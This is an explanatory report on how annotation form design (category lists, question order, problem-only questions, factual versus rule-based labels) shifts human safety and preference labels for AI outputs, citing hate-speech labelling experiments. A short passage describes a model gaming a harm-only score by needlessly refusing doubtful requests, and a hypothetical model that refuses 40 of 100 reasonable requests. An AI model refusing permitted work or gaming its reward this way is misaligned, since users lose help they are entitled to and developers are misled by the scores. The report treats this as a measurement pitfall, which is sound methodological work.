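# How rating categories and a focus on problems shape human judgments of AI outputs

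## What annotators are asked, and how a form can change the answer

AI developers and researchers pay people, called annotators, to judge what AI systems produce. A crowdworker might mark whether a chatbot's reply is dangerous, for instance, or a contractor might pick the better of two summaries. Developers use these judgments to compare models, to decide whether one is safe enough to release, and to train the next one. Annotators usually fill in an annotation form, which here means everything they see apart from the output itself: the instructions, the questions, the answer options, and their order and layout. Many forms contain a taxonomy, a fixed list of categories from which the annotator must choose, and some let annotators record only faults.

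A form limits what annotators can report, and it can also change what they think is worth reporting. Survey researchers have long known this about questionnaires. Martin's review of the field, *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (2006), dates one of the best-known demonstrations to 1941. Researchers working on AI training data took up the subject much later. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) use the title phrase to mean how the collection method affects the labels and the models that developers train with them.

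### One labelling task from start to finish

Kern and colleagues describe each step of the annotation process in their study. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a crowdsourcing platform, and paid them a fixed hourly wage. Each annotator first read a tutorial that defined hate speech and offensive language and gave examples of tweets containing one, both or neither. The annotator then read up to 50 tweets and judged whether each contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. Annotators could reopen the definitions at any time. People wrote these tweets, but labelling a chatbot's answers follows the same steps.

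Kern and colleagues collected three annotations of every tweet for each version of the form. Annotators often disagree, and a common solution is a majority vote. The team used the most frequent label to compare versions of the form, but kept all three labels to train models, so the training data still showed when annotators had split two to one over whether a tweet was hate speech. They trained BERT, an existing language model, to predict from a tweet's text what an annotator would answer. Such a model can label text that no annotator has seen, and its labels reproduce any effect the form had on the original answers.

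The annotators in that study produced safety labels, which are judgments of whether, how or how badly an item is harmful or breaks a rule. A flag is a mark that an output has a problem, and the flag rate is the share of outputs with a flag. The flag rate can differ from the prevalence, the true share of outputs that have the problem, because a new form can change the flag rate while the outputs, and so the prevalence, stay the same.

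Preference labels, by contrast, record which of two or more outputs an annotator judges better, or the score an annotator gives one output for how good it is. Their main use is in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. People compare outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a numerical score. Developers then train the original system to produce outputs that score well. The survey also lists other kinds of feedback the method can use, including rankings, simple good-or-bad verdicts, corrections and comments in ordinary language.

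The usual way to turn comparisons into scores gives each output a number, *r*, and sets the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B at

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A leads by one point. Developers fit the scores so that these probabilities match the choices people made. The formula includes only those choices, not the annotators' reasons, so a reward model trained this way cannot directly distinguish an answer that won because it was useful from one that won because it was evasive and contained nothing to object to.

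### Four distortions

Survey researchers distinguish open questions, which people answer in their own words, from closed questions, where they pick from a list. Annotation forms, like surveys, rely heavily on closed questions, largely to save money. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, points out that closed questions came to dominate because open answers were harder and more expensive to code, not because open questions had proved weak measures of opinion. However, *Can we trust measures of trust?*, a comparison of the two formats, notes that people skip open questions more often and that coders make mistakes when sorting the answers into categories.

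A closed question can miss a problem that many people have in mind. The clearest example is an experiment by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, which Martin recounts. They asked Americans for the most important problem facing the country, giving some an open question and others a list drawn from answers to the open question in an earlier survey. Just as interviewing began, a long cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five respondents to the open question named food or energy shortages. The list had no such category, and only one person who received it mentioned the subject.

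Those respondents were free to mention energy. Martin explains their silence by the ordinary rules of conversation. People assume that at least one of the answers they are offered is right, so they rarely volunteer a different one. *Wiki surveys* (2012), which proposes questionnaires to which respondents can add their own options, concludes that researchers who write all the choices also limit what they can learn. A taxonomy of AI harms can fail in the same way, because its designers work from the faults they have already seen, and a new model may have new ones.

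Even without a list of answers to choose from, a question's wording can keep people from mentioning an issue. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned people in a national sample one of four open questions, and 211 to 237 people answered each. When asked for the most important problem facing the country today, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When asked which problem would most threaten the world in the future if nobody acted against it, 10% named the economy and 25% named the environment, making it the most common answer. A telephone survey of about a thousand people produced much the same reversal. The two questions are about different things, the country today and the world's future, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense, where only the wording changes. A newspaper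 that asked only the first question, the traditional one, would have sincerely reported that Americans hardly cared about the environment. Yeager, Larson and colleagues recommend asking both.

When a form lacks the right category, annotators may say nothing about the matter or put it in the nearest category available. The tweets that Kern and colleagues used already carried labels from an earlier project, whose annotators had to treat hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive. Kern and colleagues thought that rule too restrictive and too difficult for annotators, and dropped it. Under the old rule, someone who found a tweet both hateful and offensive had to leave out one of the two judgments, and later readers of the data could not see which annotators had done so. Fixed categories can also draw answers from people who have no opinion. *Exploring public discourses about emerging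 technologies* observes that in surveys on science policy, many respondents who know little or nothing about a technology pick one of the fixed answers anyway, because people in an interview are expected to answer. When people rate AI outputs, forced choices like these can leave the total number of flags about right but distort the breakdown by type, which matters a good deal to an engineer deciding which fault to fix.

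A residual category, an "Other" option with or without a text box, sometimes captures answers that don't fit the listed categories. Martin reports that when the US census form asked about race before Hispanic origin, many Hispanic respondents found no race that described them, ticked "other" and wrote in "Hispanic". They were less likely to do this when the Hispanic-origin question came first. So people do use the box for something as personal as their own identity. The example from the winter of the energy shortage suggests they are less willing to go beyond the listed options to report a fact about the world, and an annotator rating the fortieth chatbot reply of the day has, if anything, less at stake.

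A list can also lead people to give answers that hardly any of them would have given unprompted. In a 1987 article in *Science*, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported an experiment with the "most important problem" question. One group answered without a list. People in the other group saw a list deliberately made up of problems that people rarely volunteer, and were explicitly told they could name something else. Few people in the first group named any of the listed problems, but many in the second group chose one. When Schuman and Presser asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life, 61.5% of people given a list chose "to think for themselves", compared with 4.6% of people who answered without one.

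In results like these, the list may have given people a new idea, or it may have reminded them of something they already believed but hadn't thought of in the moment. With opinions it is hard to tell which, because there is no fact to check the answer against. An experiment by Elizabeth Loftus, also in Martin's review, asked about something that could be checked. Loftus showed people films of car accidents, then asked some whether they had seen "a" broken headlight and others whether they had seen "the" broken headlight, which assumes there was one. People asked about "the" broken headlight were more likely to say yes whether or not the film contained one, so at least some of the extra reports were false. A row of boxes labelled with specific harms can affect annotators in a similar way. Some of the extra flags will be real problems that they would otherwise have missed, and some will be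 false.

The wording of a question can also change how many outputs annotators flag, even if the categories stay the same. Every annotator has a decision threshold, the amount of evidence of a problem they need before they flag an output. This is separate from how well they can tell good outputs from bad. Two annotators may rank a hundred replies identically, yet one may flag the worst thirty and the other only the worst five. Wording can move this threshold. In the 1941 demonstration, which later researchers repeated in the United States and Germany, some people were asked whether the country should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. Not allowing a speech is in practice the same as forbidding it, yet support for free speech was more than 20 percentage points higher when the question used "forbid". People apparently needed more conviction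 to choose the harsher verb. By analogy, annotators will probably answer yes to "Should the developer block this reply?" less often than they answer no to "Is this reply acceptable?"

The other items in a set can also affect how people rate an item. Martin gives the example of a list of public figures whose morals people have to rate. Adding Mother Teresa will probably lower everyone else's ratings, because respondents stretch the scale to fit the extremes they see. Similarly, one appalling output in a batch may make the merely bad ones look tolerable. Annotators' thresholds may also shift when real problems become rare.

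Answers can still be useful even when the form affects them. Schuman (2012), looking back on the *Science* article in a *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us (Or Not!)"*, rejects both "survey fundamentalism", which takes the percentages as a literal picture of opinion, and "survey cynicism", which holds that a clever pollster can get any result. For a survey on the use of animals from pounds in medical research, he had supporters and opponents write the questionnaire together. They could not agree on the wording of two questions, so he tested both versions of each on random halves of the sample. The wording had little effect on the results for one question and a clear effect for the other. Open and closed questions can also produce similar results. Reja, Manfreda, Hlebec and Vehovar (2003) compared them in an online survey about the most important problem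 facing the internet and found many similarities in how the answers ranked. It is hard to guess in advance which choices on a form will matter, and the straightforward way to find out is to split respondents randomly between two versions.

### The cheapest answer

People rely on a list partly because it is easy. Survey researchers use the term "satisficing" for settling on a good enough answer, often the first acceptable one, instead of weighing every option. Kern and colleagues cite evidence that people even give answers they know to be incorrect to shorten a questionnaire when it allows this.

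Labelling is repetitive paid work, so it is reasonable to expect even conscientious annotators to satisfice, or settle for an answer that is good enough. The effect on the flag rate depends on which answer takes the least effort. If a flag opens three further questions, on type, severity and reason, annotators soon learn that "no problem" gets them to the next item faster, and they leave doubtful cases unflagged. If a form instead requires a written justification for a clean verdict, they have an incentive to flag those cases. With a long taxonomy, annotators who satisfice stop at the first category that seems to fit, so categories near the top may collect cases that belong further down. A text box beside "Other" may also discourage annotators from choosing it, since every other option takes only a click.

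### Negativity bias and questions about problems

Annotators' reports often contain far more complaints than compliments. We call any such difference a reporting asymmetry. The annotators and the form may each contribute to it, and a team can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

The cause in the annotators is negativity bias, the tendency to give bad features more attention or weight than equally strong good ones. Two reviews from 2001 remain the standard references. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman gathered evidence that bad events affect people more than good events of the same size, and that people tend to judge a mixture of good and bad as worse than the sum of its parts. They often used contamination as an example, since a cockroach's brief contact with a meal ruins it, but brief contact with delicious food doesn't make a plate of cockroaches appetising. They also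 argued that people have more finely divided ideas and vocabulary for bad things than for good ones, which may be one reason taxonomies of faults are easier to produce than taxonomies of merits. In "Bad Is Stronger Than Good", Roy Baumeister and colleagues surveyed research on close relationships, emotions, learning, first impressions and other areas, and reported hardly any exceptions to the pattern.

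The bias toward negative evidence has an exception that matters for rating AI. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in the late 1980s that people give weight to the behavior that is most informative about a person. In moral matters that is usually a bad act, since dishonest people behave honestly much of the time while honest people seldom steal. In matters of ability it is often a good performance, since a weak chess player will not beat a grandmaster but a grandmaster sometimes plays badly. If they are right, the bias should be strong when an annotator judges whether a model is safe, and might weaken or reverse when the same annotator judges how clever it is. This is an inference from how people judge each other, and it may not hold for machines.

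A bias is not necessarily a malfunction. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018), written for machine learning researchers, describes a long dispute over whether biases are errors, by-products of mental processes that otherwise work well, or useful adaptations. An annotator who is quick to notice danger is good at part of the job. This becomes a problem when someone reads the resulting count of problems as a balanced account of the model.

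The form itself is a simpler cause. If every question is about problems, even impartial annotators can report only problems. Martin notes that people also leave out what they think the questioner already knows, so an annotator may not mention that a reply was fluent and correct, even when the form has space for it. Complaints may also outnumber compliments because the model is bad.

An experiment can isolate the form's effect by keeping the outputs and the type of annotator fixed and randomly assigning half the annotators a form that also asks about merits, with questions that match those about faults in number, detail and effort. Whatever part of the asymmetry disappears was due to the form, and the rest still has to be explained by the annotators' leanings or the outputs themselves. The questions about merits need to be substantive, because adding only "or is it fine?" to the end of a list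 of harms may well have no effect. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, as Martin reports them, adding "or do you oppose such a law?" to a question made no apparent difference to the answers, while adding a reason to oppose the law consistently moved people towards opposing it.

### Two models and two rankings

A made-up example shows how a form about problems can affect the results even when the annotators have no bias. Two chatbots each respond to the same 100 requests. A harmful answer is one the chatbot should not have given, a needless refusal turns down a reasonable request, and no output counts as both.

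| Per 100 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 10 | 5 |
| Needless refusals | 5 | 40 |
| Both kinds of problem | 15 | 45 |
| Neither problem | 85 | 55 |

Suppose the same annotators review the same outputs on two different forms, catching every problem each form covers and inventing none. On a form that covers only harm, A gets 10 flags and B gets 5, so B ranks first. On a form that also counts refusals, A gets 15 flags and B gets 45, so A ranks first.

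Many errors would not change the ranking. If annotators using the harm-only form missed half of the harmful answers from both models, the counts would fall to 5 for A and 2.5 for B, and B would still lead. If the list prompted ten false flags for each model, the counts would be 20 and 15, and B would still lead. These errors change the rates but not the ranking because they affect both models in the same way. Leaving out refusals favors B, which has 35 more refusals than A but only 5 fewer harmful answers, so the omission is large enough to reverse the ranking.

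The longer form is not necessarily right. Adding A's 10 harmful answers to its 5 needless refusals assumes that the two are equally bad, which few people believe. If one harmful answer counts as much as *w* refusals, A's total is 10*w* + 5 and B's is 5*w* + 40, so B has the lower total whenever *w* is greater than 7. Someone who thinks that giving out dangerous instructions is twenty times as bad as refusing a recipe should prefer B, and someone who thinks it is three times as bad should prefer A. The harm-only form gives the same order as a very large *w*, although annotators were not asked to choose *w*.

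This matters more if the developer then trains a model on these labels. If the score counts only harmful answers, refusals don't lower it, so a model can improve its score by refusing anything that looks remotely doubtful. The developer would be training towards B while the score steadily improved.

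## Hate speech labels collected with five versions of one form

Kern and colleagues tested how much the layout of a form affects the labels when the definitions, examples and tweets stay the same. They arranged the questions about hate speech and offensive language in five ways and randomly assigned each annotator to one arrangement. Each of the 3,000 tweets received 15 judgments, three per arrangement.

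The team drew the tweets from the earlier project's collection of 25,000 and deliberately included many that its annotators had disagreed about. According to the published breakdown, those annotators had been unanimous on only about 36% of the sample. The form's design can do little to change people's answers on clear cases, so its effects are probably larger here than in an ordinary stream of tweets.

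The simplest form showed the tweet and the options "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on one screen. Annotators could tick both of the first two. Kern and colleagues suspect that most projects use something like this, because it takes the fewest clicks. Two other forms asked about hate speech and offensive language on separate screens for each tweet, and differed only in which question came first. In the remaining two, annotators answered one question for their whole batch of tweets, then went through the batch again to answer the other.

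| Form | Hate speech flags | Relative to one screen | Offensive language flags | Relative to one screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 26.8% | – | 51.6% | – |
| Paired screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | +10% | 58.8% | +14% |
| Paired screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | +5% | 58.5% | +13% |
| Whole batch, hate speech first | 33.5% | +25% | 54.4% | +5% |
| Whole batch, offensive language first | 31.8% | +19% | 59.0% | +14% |

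The hate speech rate was 6.7 percentage points higher on the whole-batch form that began with hate speech than on the one-screen form, which is 25% more flags on the same tweets. A company that switched from the one-screen form to the other between annual reports could report that much more hate speech even if people's posts hadn't changed. For offensive language, the largest gap was 7.4 points, or 14%. The one-screen form produced the fewest flags of both kinds, but the other forms ranked differently for the two labels. The form with the most hate speech flags had the second-fewest flags for offensive language.

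Annotators using different forms also flagged different tweets. Kern and colleagues compared the majority labels from each form using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between pairs of forms ran from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. These figures overstate the effect of the forms, because each form had its own annotators, and two groups using an identical form would also disagree. Without a baseline for that disagreement, we can't tell how much is due to layout. The differences between pairs of forms are more informative. On offensive language, the four two-question forms agreed with each other at 0.70 or above, while the one-screen form agreed with none of them above 0.66.

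### The models trained on each form

For each form, the team trained BERT on the labels for 2,250 tweets and kept the other 750 for testing. They repeated the training ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on flagged and unflagged cases, so guessing scores 50%. Against test labels pooled from all five forms, the offensive-language models scored between 77.2% and 80.2% and the hate speech models between 68.1% and 70.4%. The paired form that began with offensive language produced both the best offensive-language model and the worst hate speech model.

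Balanced accuracy depends on how readily a model flags tweets. The second measure, ROC-AUC, depends only on how the model ranks them, because it is the chance that a tweet that annotators flagged gets a higher score than one they didn't. ROC-AUC varied little between training forms, from 0.846 to 0.866 for offensive language and from 0.794 to 0.806 for hate speech. The hate speech model trained on one-screen labels came first on ROC-AUC but fourth on balanced accuracy. The form therefore seems to have affected how readily the models flagged tweets more than how they ranked them.

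The models' predictions agreed with each other more than the annotators' labels had. For hate speech, alpha between models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. A model that learns from thousands of labels smooths out many individual quirks, so the higher agreement suggests that those quirks caused much of the annotators' disagreement. For offensive language, the one-screen model still differed from the rest. Its alpha with the other models was 0.68 to 0.75, while alpha among those models was 0.86 to 0.90, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance.

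Kern and colleagues found that models did no better when the test labels came from the same form as their training labels. Performance depended more on which form had produced the test labels, regardless of the form used for training. Offensive-language models did worse than average against one-screen labels, while hate speech models did best against them. A developer could therefore raise or lower a model's reported accuracy by changing the form used to label the test set, without changing the model.

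The team also tracked how quickly the models improved with more data. Hate speech models needed more labels to become acceptable when the labels came from the whole-batch form that began with offensive language. This evidence is weaker because the team trained only one model for each form and amount of data.

### Effort, order and fatigue

The team assigned the forms at random, so differences between the people who used them are very unlikely to explain the differences in flag rates. It is much less clear why the forms had these effects.

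Kern and colleagues offer several explanations for the low rates on the one-screen form. Annotators may have satisficed, ticking only one box when two applied. The position of the hate speech button, which came first, may have mattered. Or seeing both labels together may have made people dwell on the distinction between them. The one-screen form differs from the others in all these respects, so the experiment cannot separate the explanations. The team writes that they should have included a sixth form with the one-screen options in reverse order.

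The two paired forms isolate the effect of question order. Annotators flagged 29.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second, while the share flagged as offensive language barely changed. Kern and colleagues report the hate speech difference as clearly significant, with a *t* value of 5.93. But with about 9,000 labels per form, 1.4 points is only about two standard errors if every label is treated as independent, and labels from the same annotator are not. This difference therefore deserves less trust than the larger ones.

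Fatigue might explain some of the results on the whole-batch forms. The hate speech rate was 33.5% when that question came in the first pass and 31.8% when it came in the second. The offensive language rate fell further, from 59.0% to 54.4%. Tired annotators might flag less, but so might annotators who had already recorded one objection to the same tweet. Fatigue also can't explain why the hate speech rate was higher on the second pass of a whole batch than on any form that dealt with one tweet at a time.

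Kern and colleagues had not tested for fatigue, but a later study from the same group came closer to doing so. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and four colleagues estimated how the chance of a flag changed with the number of items an annotator had already done. Beck's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), reports that annotators became less likely to flag content as hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was statistically significant but small, so it supports some drift towards leniency but does not obviously account for a drop of 4.6 points.

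### A shortcut in the earlier experiment

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which the same group found larger differences. According to the summary by Kern and colleagues, annotators using a single screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. The rates were 46.6% and 35.4% when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when the offensive-language question came first. Kern and colleagues call this last result the converse of the one before, which is puzzling, because annotators labelled fewer tweets as offensive when that question came first.

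Eckman, Beck and colleagues describe the layouts in their slides on the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022). Each of the 1,007 annotators labelled 20 tweets. On the single screen, they had to choose the one category that fitted best. When hate speech came first, the offensive-language question appeared only after a "no". When offensive language came first, the hate speech question appeared only after a "yes". On that last form, every tweet labelled hateful had already been labelled offensive, so the total share labelled offensive could not be smaller than the 39.3% labelled hateful. The 33.8% must therefore cover only tweets labelled offensive but not hateful.

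The share of tweets with any flag, which is the sum of the two rates, was 81.3% on the single screen, 82.0% with hate speech first and 73.1% with offensive language first. When offensive language came first, "no" finished the tweet and "yes" brought up another question, and this form had the lowest total. When hate speech came first, "yes" finished the tweet, and this form had the highest hate speech rate. Both results would be expected if some annotators chose answers that let them skip a question, but they don't prove it, because the order of the questions also changed. The hate speech rate differed by 7.3 points between these two forms, but by only 1.4 points between the paired forms in the later experiment, where both questions always appeared. This only weakly suggests that annotators were avoiding the extra question, because the tweets were also different.

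The slides also report a much larger effect, unrelated to the questions. Annotators labelled tweets of middling severity as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. The difference is in the direction expected from Martin's account of rating scales. Eckman and colleagues present it as "some evidence" from preliminary results, and warn that putting items in a deliberate order may backfire.

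An annotator on a different project noticed a similar shift in their own scores. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that after several highly subjective texts in a row, this person felt more alert to objectivity and tended to give the next texts lower subjectivity scores. This is one person's impression, but no experimenter suggested it.

### Other forms and other annotators

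Kern and colleagues studied only English tweets and annotators in the United States, and they caution that results could differ elsewhere. More recent studies have changed other parts of the labelling process. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 annotators completed an extra step before labelling, meant to draw on their own experience, and 44 did not. The first group's average harm rating was about 12% higher (3.12 against 2.78). Their labels for the same item also varied more, and their median session lasted 51 minutes instead of 44. The difference in harm ratings has a *p* value of 0.029 when each participant counts once. This figure is more appropriate than the *p* value below 0.0001 obtained by counting every rating separately, because ratings by the same person are not independent evidence.

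Effort also mattered in an experiment from Beck's dissertation, in which annotators reviewed labels they were told were AI-generated. They were less likely to correct a label when reporting an error required them to supply the right value. Annotators who were more sceptical of AI judged the labels more accurately.

Developers increasingly use language models to label data. Kern and colleagues left open whether models are sensitive to the structure of a task, but they are sensitive to its wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested versions of a prompt that all had the same intended meaning. Restructuring the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions, while replacing words with synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could easily have been chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026)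 found that a model's answers generally vary more between prompts on texts where human coders disagree, although this differs from model to model. Replacing annotators with a model therefore doesn't remove the problem, and borderline items seem to be the most vulnerable whether people or models label them. None of this newer work tests the five layouts on chatbot replies, so the percentages from the tweet experiments are a reason to check a safety form but can't be used to estimate its error.

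### A yes/no question and five kinds of hate

In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) changed the number of categories, which had stayed the same in the layout changes described so far. They asked 109 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another crowdsourcing platform, to look for hate speech against women. Each worker first labelled 15 tweets as hate speech or not, then labelled 15 different tweets as "not hate speech" or one of five types of hate speech: threats and violent abuse, sexualised abuse, other objectifying speech, other contemptuous speech, or any other hate speech.

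Three of the researchers, including a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law, had already agreed on a label for each tweet. The flag rates below come from the published counts, which cover 1,526 crowd labels for each task. A label of any of the five types counts as a flag.

| Tweets | Yes/no form | Five-type form |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 36% | 59% |
| Hateful, according to the experts | 50% | 75% |
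| Not hateful, according to the experts | 28% | 50% |

Hettiachchi and colleagues note that workers identified more of the hateful tweets in the second task. Workers also flagged half of the tweets that the experts considered harmless. The gap between the flag rates for hateful and harmless tweets was 23 percentage points on the first form and 25 on the second, so workers had become barely better at telling the two apart. They had mostly lowered their threshold for flagging a tweet, and so flagged many more of both kinds.

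The extra detail was not very reliable either. In the second task, workers chose the same type as the experts for 126 of the 401 flags they gave to hateful tweets (about 31%). Picking one of the five types at random would have matched 20% of the time. Agreement between workers on the type was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.09.

The study can't establish that a longer list of harms produces more flags, because everyone did the yes/no task first and the five-type task second, on different tweets. The second task also came with more guidance and examples. Five of its six options were flags, so a worker clicking at random would flag 83% of tweets instead of 50%. Random clicking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it would have to account for about two-thirds of all answers to produce a rise this large, and the team had excluded workers who failed its attention checks. The general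 decline in flags over a task that Beck describes would have lowered the rate. The longer list and the fuller guidance remain good candidate explanations, but a new experiment would have to assign the forms at random to separate their effects from the effect of task order.

The choice of form could also change a researcher's conclusion about whether men and women see misogyny differently. On the yes/no form, women flagged 42% of tweets and men 31%, a statistically significant difference. On the five-type form, the difference was not significant. Left-leaning workers flagged less than right-leaning workers on both forms.

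In interviews with nine other workers, one described a tweet that felt aggressive but didn't personally bother them. They wanted a third, borderline category. The yes/no form had none, so they chose "hate speech", and their label looks the same as one from a worker who had no doubts.

### Noise or a different measurement

Kern and colleagues describe two interpretations of such differences. If every tweet has a true label, the form's layout adds noise around it. If the labels from different forms are equally valid, the form's designer has changed what "hate speech" means in the data, which they call "researcher-induced concept drift".

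Some of the paper's results don't fit the second reading well. If each form had captured its own version of hate speech, a model trained on one form's labels should have predicted that form's labels best, and none did. The first reading also has a problem if "noise" means random error. Random errors tend to cancel out as more people label each item, but the effect of a layout does not. Having a hundred people label each tweet on the one-screen form would only give a more precise estimate of the rate for that form.

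Which reading makes more sense probably depends on the question. Whether a chatbot's reply contains a working password is a matter of fact, so a form that leads annotators to miss it is worse. For a disputed insult, there may be no fact to find. Expert labels do not always help. In the study of misogynistic tweets, the experts used the five-type taxonomy, so their labels are not a neutral standard for judging the yes/no form.

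None of the five layouts was the best, and Kern and colleagues recommend using several and documenting them. In practice, a team would randomly assign annotators to versions of the form, store the version with each label, and report results for each version as well as the total. Kern and colleagues have published their labels this way, in a dataset called *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*. They suggest that poor documentation may explain why other researchers struggled to recreate two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter observe in *Position* that few AI researchers have any training in collecting data, and they argue that the field should learn from survey methodology.

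Averaging the five forms gives a hate speech rate of 30.0%. This average is no more accurate than the rate from any single form, since weighting the forms equally is also a design choice. The range across forms, from 27% to 34%, is more useful. If a developer reports a three-point drop in hate speech but collected the new labels with a different form, the change of form could explain the drop.

Using the same mix of forms for two models makes the comparison fairer, as long as a layout that raises the flag rate does so about equally for both. The tweet experiments didn't compare systems, so they show that layout changes rates but not whether it can reverse a ranking. Randomising the form also covers only what the designers thought to vary. All five forms that Kern and colleagues tested used the same two categories and definitions, so a fault in either would have affected every version.

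## Asking whether a feature is present or whether a rule is broken

All five forms that Kern and colleagues tested asked what a tweet contained, not what should happen to it. Developers often use answers like these to enforce rules. For instance, they ask annotators whether a text contains obscene language, then treat every text that does as breaking the rule against it. This assumes that annotators would have reached the same verdicts if shown the rule and asked whether the text broke it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that people who were asked about the rule reported fewer violations.

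### Four rules and two ways to apply them

The team wrote four fictional rules based on real dress codes, school meal policies, apartment pet policies and forum guidelines. Each rule listed three features, and having any one of them was enough to break the rule.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | Extra violations when derived from features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 points |
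| Meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets | A dog that is large, not well groomed or apparently aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each setting, the team took 2,000 photos or comments from existing datasets. They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk, and 20 people labelled each item under each version of the task.

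In one version, annotators said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If an annotator answered yes for at least one feature, the team recorded that annotator's label as a violation. The paper calls these labels "descriptive", but this report calls them "factual" because another paper discussed below uses "descriptive" differently. In the second version, which produced normative labels, annotators read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

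In an invented example, 20 people are asked about the features of a stocky, slightly scruffy dog in a photo. Eleven call it large, two others say it is not well groomed, and nobody thinks it looks aggressive. Thirteen people have reported at least one forbidden feature, so the factual violation rate is 65%. Another 20 people read the pet policy, and eight of them (40%) say the dog breaks it. If the landlord goes by majority vote, the dog has to leave under the first method and can stay under the second.

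On average, the real differences ran in the same direction in all four settings. They also appeared for 11 of the 12 individual features, which fewer people reported when they were also judging the rule.

Items that annotators disagreed about were usually the most affected. Balagopalan and colleagues tested each item separately and found a statistically significant difference for 37.8% of the meals, rising to 63% among the contentious ones. For comments, the figure was only 3.5%, which is no more than chance would produce, since a test at the 5% level can give false positives for up to 5% of items. The evidence for comments, the setting closest to chatbot replies, is therefore a small average shift across 2,000 items rather than a clear change in the verdict on particular comments.

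The team released the versions in batches, one after another, rather than randomly assigning people to them in the usual way, and blocked anyone who had done one version from doing another in the same setting. Different kinds of workers could have been online at different times, although the gap remained when the team controlled for age and gender among the people who had reported them. The very small *p* values also warrant some caution, because in the meals setting only 241 people supplied the 40,000 factual judgments. The gap went in the same direction in four settings with separately recruited workers, which is harder to dismiss. Its size is less likely than its direction to hold for other items, because the team deliberately picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present.

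### Models trained on the two kinds of label

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using normative labels as the correct answers. In all four settings, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

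For comments, switching a small language model from factual to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model raised it by 2.1 points. But results varied a lot between training runs, and the accuracy gap between the two kinds of label was significant in some tests but not all.

The choice of test labels favours the models trained on normative labels. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an automated judge is supposed to reproduce the judgments people make. But a school that wants to ban every meal with a significant amount of fried food might prefer the harsher model. The experiment shows that factual labels produce harsher models, but whether those models are worse depends on the purpose of the rule.

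The team compared labels, not AI systems, so their results don't show whether the choice of question can change how systems rank. It could if one system produces more borderline outputs than another. Suppose model A gives 10 clearly forbidden replies, while model B gives 4 and another 20 that are borderline. If 60% of the borderline replies count as violations under factual labels, B has 16 violations and looks worse than A. If only 20% count under normative labels, B has 8 and looks better.

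### Why people hold back

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators give an item the benefit of the doubt when asked whether it breaks a rule. Annotators who feel that a wrong verdict might harm somebody, while a factual error only misdescribes the world, will need stronger evidence to say that a rule is broken than to say that a feature is present.

A simple calculation shows how this would work. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that the item breaks the rule. Reporting a violation has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false accusation, and letting the item pass has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. The annotator should report a violation when the first amount is smaller, which happens when

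*p* > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a miss).

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for calling an item a violation is a 50% probability that it breaks the rule. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 67%, and every item with a probability between 50% and 67% changes from a violation to a pass.

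This explanation is plausible but unproven. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Zewe quotes Balagopalan as saying that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens". The pattern across settings doesn't obviously support the explanation either. If people hold back to avoid harming someone, the gap should arguably be largest when they judge a person's clothes or comments, but it was larger for plates of food and dogs.

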